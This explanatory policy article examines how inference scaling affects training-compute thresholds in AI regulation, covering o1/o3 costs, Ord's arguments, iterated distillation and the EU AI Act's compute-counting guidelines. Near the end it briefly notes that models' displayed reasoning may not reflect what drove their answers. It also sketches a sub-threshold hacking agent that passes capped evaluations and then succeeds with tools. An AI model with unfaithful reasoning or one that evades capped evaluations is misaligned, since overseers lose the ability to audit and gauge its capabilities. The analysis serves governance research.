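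Repeated sampling added to the gains from longer reasoning. With 1,000 answers per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1's score on AIME rose from 74% to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no further training, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

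### The price of o3's score on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute.

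| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels, so the high-compute setting made more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute roughly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who has written a series of essays on inference scaling, told 80,000 Hours that o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in minutes.

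The dollar figures are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time. ARC Prize has since estimated the cost by multiplying the token count by the prices of other OpenAI models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the best configuration rose from about $3,000 per puzzle to perhaps $30,000. The table uses ARC Prize's December 2025 revision.

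The scores also call for some caution because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the test's public practice puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same test at $0.52 per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. This was a fiftieth of the cost of o3's low-compute setting and about 1/8,800 of the cost of its high-compute setting. The cost probably fell partly because developers had an extra year to prepare for a famous test. Even so, the expensive run in 2024 was an early sign of what a much cheaper model could soon do.

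### What reasoning training cost

DeepSeek-R1 is the best case for estimating how much compute reasoning training takes, because DeepSeek published more than its rivals and R1 scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, and that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during it. The standard formulas give nearly the same compute figure. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, generating 2 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them takes another 4.4 × 10^23.

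DeepSeek's own figure is lower. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1's training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. By either account, DeepSeek spent far more on pre-training than on teaching the model to reason.

Pre-training had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate brings the total to 3.6 × 10^24, little more than a third of the European threshold of 10^25. Within months of o1's release, DeepSeek had published the parameters of a model with similar benchmark scores and training compute well below the threshold.

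Some developers used even less compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of the compute used to pre-train the Meta model it came from, and Microsoft used less than 10^20 FLOP on Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had first learned to imitate chains of reasoning written by other companies' models, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft. Much of the work had therefore gone into training and running those other models, which a count of each model's own reinforcement learning doesn't include.

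### How fast reasoning training grew

A developer that starts from such a small amount of compute can increase it very quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and released o3 four months later. Epoch AI thinks the tenfold figure almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone. It estimates that compute for reasoning training generally grows about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

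Reasoning training could grow this fast without adding much to a model's total training compute. The table shows what would happen to Model A, whose pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Reasoning training, as a share of pre-training | Model A's total training compute | Effect on the total of the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 times |
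| 100% | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.5 times |

Increasing reasoning training tenfold, from 1% to 10%, would leave Model A just below the European threshold, and a second tenfold increase would take it well past. At a rate of one tenfold increase every four months, the two would take eight months. After that, a developer could increase reasoning training only about as fast as its whole training budget, which Epoch AI estimates grows around fourfold a year.

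Ord (2025) observes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he still expected room for roughly one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute before it matched pre-training.

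Thresholds normally count pre-training and post-training compute together, and Epoch AI argues that this sum is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Between GPT-4o and o1 at its high setting, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. Reasoning training had probably taken less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead. A FLOP of reasoning training therefore raised scores much more than a FLOP of pre-training would have, but the sum counts them equally. Two models with the same total can differ widely in capability if their developers divided the compute differently.

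This argument assumes that reasoning training keeps its advantage as it grows. If its returns fall quickly, total training compute might overstate, rather than understate, the capability of a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a tenfold gain

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain from reasoning as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve linking pre-training compute to benchmark scores for models from one family. It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart, then divided this by the amount the ordinary model had received. On GPQA Diamond, matching o1's score would take about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Across the comparisons, the gain ranged from about 1 to 100 times,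 with a central estimate of 10.

On these tests, a reasoning model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP might match an ordinary model of the previous generation trained with nearly 10^26. This estimate is rough because it rests on little data and on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and little on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics gained the most, perhaps because answers are easy to check and developers worked hardest on it.

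Users can turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it possible to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. It measured the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off, then the further gain from turning thinking on. The two gains were about equal. Because they multiply, each would be about threefold in a tenfold total gain.

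Even with thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of what looked like a gain from training came from extra inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. The gain from training alone is the distance between that line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's answer length. The rest of the gain comes from the newer model's longer answers.

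| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The answers were up to 30 times longer. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, and Ord acknowledges that a straight line fits less well near either limit. This partly explains the extreme split on the practice AIME. Longer answers still contributed more when he used a curve. A bigger limitation is that all three results come from one pair of models.

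The training still mattered, despite these percentages. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would presumably have gained far less from 30 times as many tokens, just as GPT-4o gained little from 64 answers. Training made the longer answers useful, and the longer answers produced most of the improvement. The exact split matters most to whoever pays for inference. Whatever the split, a training-compute threshold would hardly have reflected the improvement, because the early reasoning training was, by Ord's estimate, about 1% of the total, and the threshold doesn't count the tokens used to answer.

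### Whether later gains also came from inference

Ord then considered the effect of scaling reinforcement learning further. He estimated the returns from OpenAI's two charts for o1, each of which he judged to cover about a hundredfold range of compute. A hundred times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart seemed consistent with this, showing scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further, leaving longer inference as the main way to turn compute into capability, which he thought would have large consequences for governance.

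Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of the argument. For a problem that a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference often seems a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also enable the model to solve new problems, but largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. The reply objects to the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points from charts without numbers. In one much smaller experiment, a better training method more than doubled the slope of the curve, so the figure may reflect OpenAI's methods in 2024 more than reinforcement learning in general.

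Newer models have also reached the same scores with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Longer inference can't explain this improvement, but extra training compute, better data or better methods could.

Another objection is that using more tokens doesn't always count as inference scaling. A model that writes a whole program uses more tokens than one that fixes a single line because the job is bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If newer models take on longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, they have become more capable, and the extra tokens only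 reflect the size of the work. The article suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably like this, but it illustrates the idea with invented data. The objection doesn't affect Ord's results for Claude, because both models answered the same questions. It applies more to claims about long software projects, where the tasks have grown.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Previously, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to new reasoning methods and gives a simplified example. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could achieve the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.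 OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

Commentators disagree about whether GPT-4.5 was a failure of pre-training. Ord takes its quiet launch and early retirement as signs that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. But in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that it had gained at least that much. If so, pre-training still worked as expected, and OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

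The reversal affects where legislators should set thresholds. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the hundredfold trend, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4 and about 10^26 for GPT-4.5. A threshold near 10^26 could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the more capable model, though the estimates are too rough to tell whether it would have. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covered both.

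These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling post-training compute doubles the total for the run, and OpenAI was adding many chips. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

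## 2025: The argument that inference scaling defeats training-compute thresholds

Ord (2025) made the fullest case against the thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025, five months after o1. He started from reports by unnamed employees of leading laboratories that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. If developers could no longer improve their models through larger pre-training runs, he reasoned, they would turn to inference, and the effect on regulation would depend on where they used the extra inference compute. They might use it in deployment, to give customers better answers, or inside the laboratory, to produce training data for the next model. Ord expected some of both, but he analyzed them separately because their consequences are so different.

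### More inference in deployment

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the branch about deployment runs like this:

1. The laws pick out potentially dangerous models by training compute and leave out the inference compute people use when they run them.
2. Extra inference compute improves a trained model's performance, much as extra training compute would have.
3. The improvement goes far enough to lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it.
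4. Somebody is willing to pay for that much inference on tasks that matter.
5. So a model below the threshold can be as dangerous as one above it, and the threshold no longer separates them.

To put a number on the improvement, Ord took the exchange rates of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson and turned them into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

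Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute. Under the rule, the extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 more orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. He gives 10^27, presumably rounding up. His sources allowed values from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, which would make the equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

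The range over which the rule holds matters more than its exact coefficient. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that inference can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute only in coding and formal proofs, so Ord's example is close to a best case. Ord did point out that a user could multiply inference by 100,000 for a handful of important problems and run the model normally the rest of the time.

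Some later results fit the argument. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers ran it with a new inference technique called recursive self-aggregation. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This small increase in inference was probably enough because the two models were already close.

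### What Ord expected to follow

Several of the other consequences Ord drew from this branch are reassuring. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run copies of the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that there would be millions. If the model needs 100 times more inference per task to reach its level of performance, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so its arrival changes the world less abruptly.

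The first systems to match human workers might also be very expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord supposed that such a system would need 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If developers got there through inference instead, each task would cost about 10,000 times more, so a worker that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. He did not spell out the calculation, but the rule of thumb gives roughly the same figure. Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 27 times the inference. But a model trained with ten times the compute would also be about three times larger and cost three times as much to run, so the inference route would cost eight or nine times more for each tenfold increase it replaced. Researchers could study these systems, and governments could see demonstrations, before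 they were cheap enough to replace many people.

Ord expected the theft of model parameters to matter less as well. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was falling about fourfold a year for a model of fixed quality, but still has to pay for inference. Ord applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run. If a model performs well only with heavy inference, a free copy is worth less to its users, and he thought it would also spread dangerous capabilities less.

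Training works best with all the chips at one site, which may need its own power plant, while inference can run in many smaller data centres. A shift towards inference would therefore weaken governments' ability to influence developers by approving power plants faster, and would make it harder for them to spot new frontier models by watching the largest sites.

### How far inference can stretch a model

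Ord considered plateaus the main limitation on his argument. Many ways of using extra inference stop helping at some point, and getting past that point takes new research. He doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the compute. The earlier experiments support this view, since majority voting barely improved after about 100 attempts and extra inference hardly helped PaLM 2 with its hardest questions.

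As evidence that developers were overcoming the plateaus, he cited ARC Prize's chart for ARC-AGI-1, on which o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and still improved. But the chart compares different models, and OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. The two settings of o3 differed in compute by a factor of only about 170. The chart shows that developers can train new models to benefit from much more inference, but it is weak evidence that anyone could give an existing model 10,000 times as much inference compute and still get better results.

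Goemans and colleagues discuss a related objection, that the underlying model still limits what inference can achieve. The best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with programming tools and found a previously unknown security flaw in software. Goemans and colleagues reply that the capabilities available to everyone are rising, so more people can do dangerous things even if the best results still come from the best models. How much this matters depends on where current models plateau, which researchers were measuring in 2026.

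### What the extra inference costs

The cost depends almost entirely on how many tasks someone wants to do. Suppose a user lets Model A write 5 million tokens, 10,000 times as much as an ordinary 500-token reply. By the simple formula, this takes 10^18 FLOP, or just under three hours on one H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, it costs about $5. A service that did the same for a billion messages a day would pay $5 billion a day.

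Companies with many customers therefore have good reason to put extra compute into training instead. Ord estimates that if deployment already takes most of a developer's compute, ten times more inference per answer multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ten times more training compute multiplies it by only about three, because the larger model takes about three times as much compute to run. This difference matters little to someone with a single important question.

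This weakens Ord's reassurance about theft and open-weight models, which holds only for people who want to use a model on a large scale. Goemans and colleagues worry that inference scaling narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones. A malicious user could then use an open-weight model instead of having to get around a company's safeguards.

High costs may not last, either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. The FrontierMath comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 is near the slow end of that range, with the cost of the same score falling about threefold in eight months. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. A 10,000-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in four to six years, depending on the rate. Part of the fall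 in cost comes from distillation, and Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest and that models below some size may never become generally capable. A high cost per use may delay mass use of a capability by a few years, but it does little to stop someone who needs to use the capability only once.

### AlphaGo Zero and iterated distillation

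Ord's other branch concerns inference inside the laboratory, and its simplest form is synthetic data. A developer can have a model work for a long time on proofs or programs, check the results by computer, and train the next model on the correct ones. For essays and similar writing, the developer could run several rounds of editing and keep only the best results. Developers have a reason to try this because good text is scarce. Although the web holds about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-level model needs for pre-training, Ord notes that court documents show the team behind Meta's Llama 3 called a pirated library of books "essential" for matching the best models.

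Synthetic data alone would mostly let developers carry on increasing pre-training as before. Ord thought the more dramatic possibility was to repeat the process many times, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest demonstration:

1. The network starts out with random parameters. It looks at a board and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
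2. Two copies play 25,000 games. Before each move, a search program consults the network thousands of times to explore what might happen next, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. This is the amplification.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual results. This is the distillation.
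4. The improved network guides a new and stronger search, and the cycle starts again.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it had defeated it by 100 games to nil. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which at 25,000 games a round makes 1,160 rounds. (Those figures come from Ord's later version. The first gave 4.9 million games and 1,960 rounds, which don't fit together.)

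By then its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, playing only its first guesses, the network had a rating of 3,055, about as strong as a professional. Training had turned an enormous amount of inference into skill that took very little compute to use. But search still added 2,130 points. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, so distillation had not made further inference pointless.

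### Whether language models can do the same

With language models, the idea is to take a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and then train a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. If this works, the new model is better than GPT-4o but uses no more compute per answer, and the developer can repeat the process with it. Ord thought that each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run, so capability could climb quickly, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing.

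Developers do carry out single steps of this kind. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, have trained reasoning models on answers written by other models, and some reports suggest that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3. But training on written-out reasoning teaches a model to reason at length, so the model still needs the inference afterwards, which Ord's ladder requires it to do without. Epoch AI observes that more reinforcement learning does not seem to make models do more steps of reasoning within a single forward pass, and that models have been getting rapidly better at this unwritten reasoning, though apparently for other reasons.

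No developer is publicly known to have repeated this process for many rounds with a language model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the revised version GovAI published in October, says this "should give pause" about how useful the method is. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Go was also an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won and searching reliably finds better moves. Mathematics and programming are the closest to Go in these respects, and Ord allows that the method might work only in those fields. Since developers keep their training methods secret, the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that nobody has succeeded.

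### Counting the inference used to make training data

A training-compute threshold works better for inference that produces training data than for inference in deployment, because the first kind can count as training compute. Erben and colleagues count it that way in their figures for AlphaGo Zero.

Suppose Model A's developer tries one round of Ord's method. The developer has the model answer 200 million questions, using 50,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and then trains it to produce the 500-token final answers without the reasoning.

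| | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's original training | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 |
| Generating the reasoning | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
| Learning from the final answers | 100 billion | 6 × 10^22 |

If the generation counts, a single round takes Model A past the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If only the learning counts, the developer can run 16 rounds and still be just below it. Ord notes that the developer could keep adjusting the same model or train a new one on the outputs. Under Erben and colleagues' definition, the generation clearly counts if the same model learns from it, but perhaps not if a new one does. How the law treats such synthetic data is a separate question.

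Enforcement could also be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that monitors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of work the chips do, but that this may become harder. Even if monitoring identified Model A's 10 trillion tokens of reasoning as inference, it would not show what the developer did with them.

Ord accepts in the October version that inference during training counts towards the European threshold, and that a developer using it heavily would cross that threshold. He still worries about when oversight begins. As he reads the Act, it starts only when the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could develop far more capable models in private, leaving the public and policymakers with an outdated idea of what AI can do. That gap is serious, but it comes from when the duties begin, since training compute would still have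 identified the model correctly.

### The low efficiency of reinforcement learning

Ord's later work on reinforcement learning affects both branches. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of each token. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, it writes a long attempt and then receives one bit of information, whether it passed.

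| Kind of training | Tokens per lesson | Most the model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems | about 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | about 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The model gets at most one bit per attempt, and only when it succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, because an expected failure carries little information. Ord estimates that, overall, reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pre-training does.

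These are upper limits, as he says, and a model may learn far less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more valuable than the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board. He guesses that the inefficiency mainly reduces breadth. Earlier models picked up skills in thousands of areas that nobody had chosen, while reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks developers train on. If so, a regulator can now infer less about a model's other abilities from a good score in mathematics.

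In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes a practical estimate that builds on his comparison of OpenAI's two charts for o1. He reads earlier studies as showing that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between one GPT generation and the next. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

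He thought developers had already increased reinforcement learning by a factor of roughly a million by November 2025, but they had started from so little that this at most doubled the cost of training. A second increase of that size would multiply the whole cost by a million. For xAI's Grok 4, trained on 200,000 chips, it would mean replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

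Epoch AI's objections to the comparison of the o1 charts apply to this estimate too. If Ord is even roughly right, though, most further gains will have to come from inference in deployment, which training-compute thresholds don't count. The estimate also supports thresholds in one respect, because a developer who tried to make up for a small pre-training run with much more reinforcement learning would soon use enough training compute to cross the threshold anyway. Iterated distillation may partly avoid the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates a complete answer learns something from every token of it.

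### What changed between February and October

Ord's two versions share most of their text, including the example of the model that goes from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, but their conclusions about thresholds differ.

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on governance by thresholds | Inference scaling would "derail" it | Inference scaling would "potentially undermine" it |
| Heading of the passage on thresholds | "Breaking the strategy" | "Complicate the strategy" |
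| Where pre-trained models stall in the scenario | About GPT-4's level | About GPT-5's level |
| Importance of stolen and open-weight models | Lower | Somewhat lower, but some misuse risks could rise |
| Iterated distillation in language models | Plausible but unproven | Plausible but unproven, with no known success |

In an added passage that supports the softer conclusion, Ord says that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capability, but that this does not mean regulators should abandon thresholds. Models above the threshold also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those with a great deal of training compute. He also gives more weight to plateaus, which he had mentioned in February mainly as something laboratories were quickly overcoming.

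These are good reasons to think that training compute still ranks models, and so that thresholds can identify the most advanced ones. If everyone can multiply inference by 1,000, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should stay ahead of one trained with 10^24. They are much weaker reasons to think that models below the threshold are safe, because someone who wants help with a chemical weapon only needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists. Ord himself adds in October that inference scaling lets more models reach the level needed for this kind of misuse, which requires only a few successful tasks, and this counts against treating every model below the threshold as harmless.

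The argument about deployment also holds if Ord was wrong about pre-training. His predictions about the number of copies and the price of the first human-level systems depend on developers shifting from training to inference. But a model below the threshold gains from extra inference whether or not other developers are training larger models, so thresholds are weak even without that shift.

### The inference gap

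Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extended the criticism from thresholds to the tests and audits that come after them. His "threshold decoupling" is essentially Ord's point about deployment. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported results with training compute well below the European threshold. The example does not clearly show that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute.

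His second criticism is that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities with a fixed amount of inference, and the results go out of date when somebody runs it with more. This applies to models above the threshold as much as to those below it, and it weakens Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as a first filter, which relied on the evaluations that follow. If evaluators allow too few tokens, a dangerous model can exceed the threshold and still pass the evaluations.

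Auditors also need to see how a system reached its answer, and Caparelli Piochi argues that reasoning models make this harder. Companies often hide the reasoning, and experiments have found the reasoning a model displays doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. Longer reasoning therefore produces more text to inspect but doesn't necessarily make the system easier to understand.

He thinks all these problems get worse when models work as agents, with tools and many steps to complete a task. He imagines a hacking agent built on a model below the training-compute threshold. Tested alone with an ordinary token budget, the model scores below the danger level. When it can also browse the web and run code, it looks up newly published vulnerabilities and keeps trying attacks until one works.

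His claim that the inference compute of such systems can far exceed the model's training compute can be true of all use added together, but it is far from true of one task. If an agent calls Model A 500 times and each call uses a million tokens, the task takes 10^20 FLOP, about 1/90,000 of Model A's training compute. If a rule added inference to training compute and kept the present thresholds, even this very long attack would barely raise the total.

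## 2025 and 2026: What the laws count and what they leave out

A developer who uses Ord's iterated distillation crosses a compute threshold only if the law counts the inference that produced the training data. The AI Act's threshold refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and a recital adds that this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other methods meant to improve a model before deployment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides most of the detail. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

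The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The two European thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, identifies general-purpose models. A model above it normally qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data. It allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

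Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a developer who releases a model under a truly free and open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties.

That exemption ends at the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk and adds stricter safety duties. This threshold matters most for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer of such a model must provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, if the model's licence qualifies for the exemption. If the model had been trained with three times the compute, its developer would face the full set of duties.

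A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the stricter class. That class is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects this level to rise over time. The developer must prove its case with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take into account at once). Both affect how much a model can gain from extra inference, so inference can be relevant to the argument even though it is not included in the compute count. The developer cannot use safeguards to support its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

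Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. The Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pre-training starts and to keep tracking it afterwards. Erben and colleagues had suggested three notices, when the developer commits the compute, when training ends and when the model is final, because an untrained model provides little evidence about its risks.

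Early notification partly addresses Ord's worry that oversight begins only when a model reaches the EU market. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is unclear whether that wording covers a model used only to produce training data for its successor. A developer that keeps a model entirely in-house and has no plans to sell it could probably still stay outside the rules.

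### What counts as training

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly updates the parameters always counts. The count starts with the main pre-training run and includes all later work by the same developer, even after release, because the Commission regards the result as the same model. Erben and colleagues had similarly recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model and allowing exclusions that meet stated criteria.

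The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards some of it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, since the developer needed them to find the 10.

The annex on counting does not name reinforcement learning, but the compute used for it almost certainly counts. The learning step updates the parameters, and the attempts the model generates contribute to its capabilities. Attempts the developer doesn't train on should also count, by analogy with discarded synthetic data.

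The Commission lets developers leave out several kinds of compute:

- testing that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- research that helps only because people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a reward model or another auxiliary model
- training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible

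Some of these exclusions will be hard to apply. Discarded samples count if the developer was selecting the best ones, but not if they came from a failed experiment. A developer who keeps very little from a large batch could describe the discarded samples either way.

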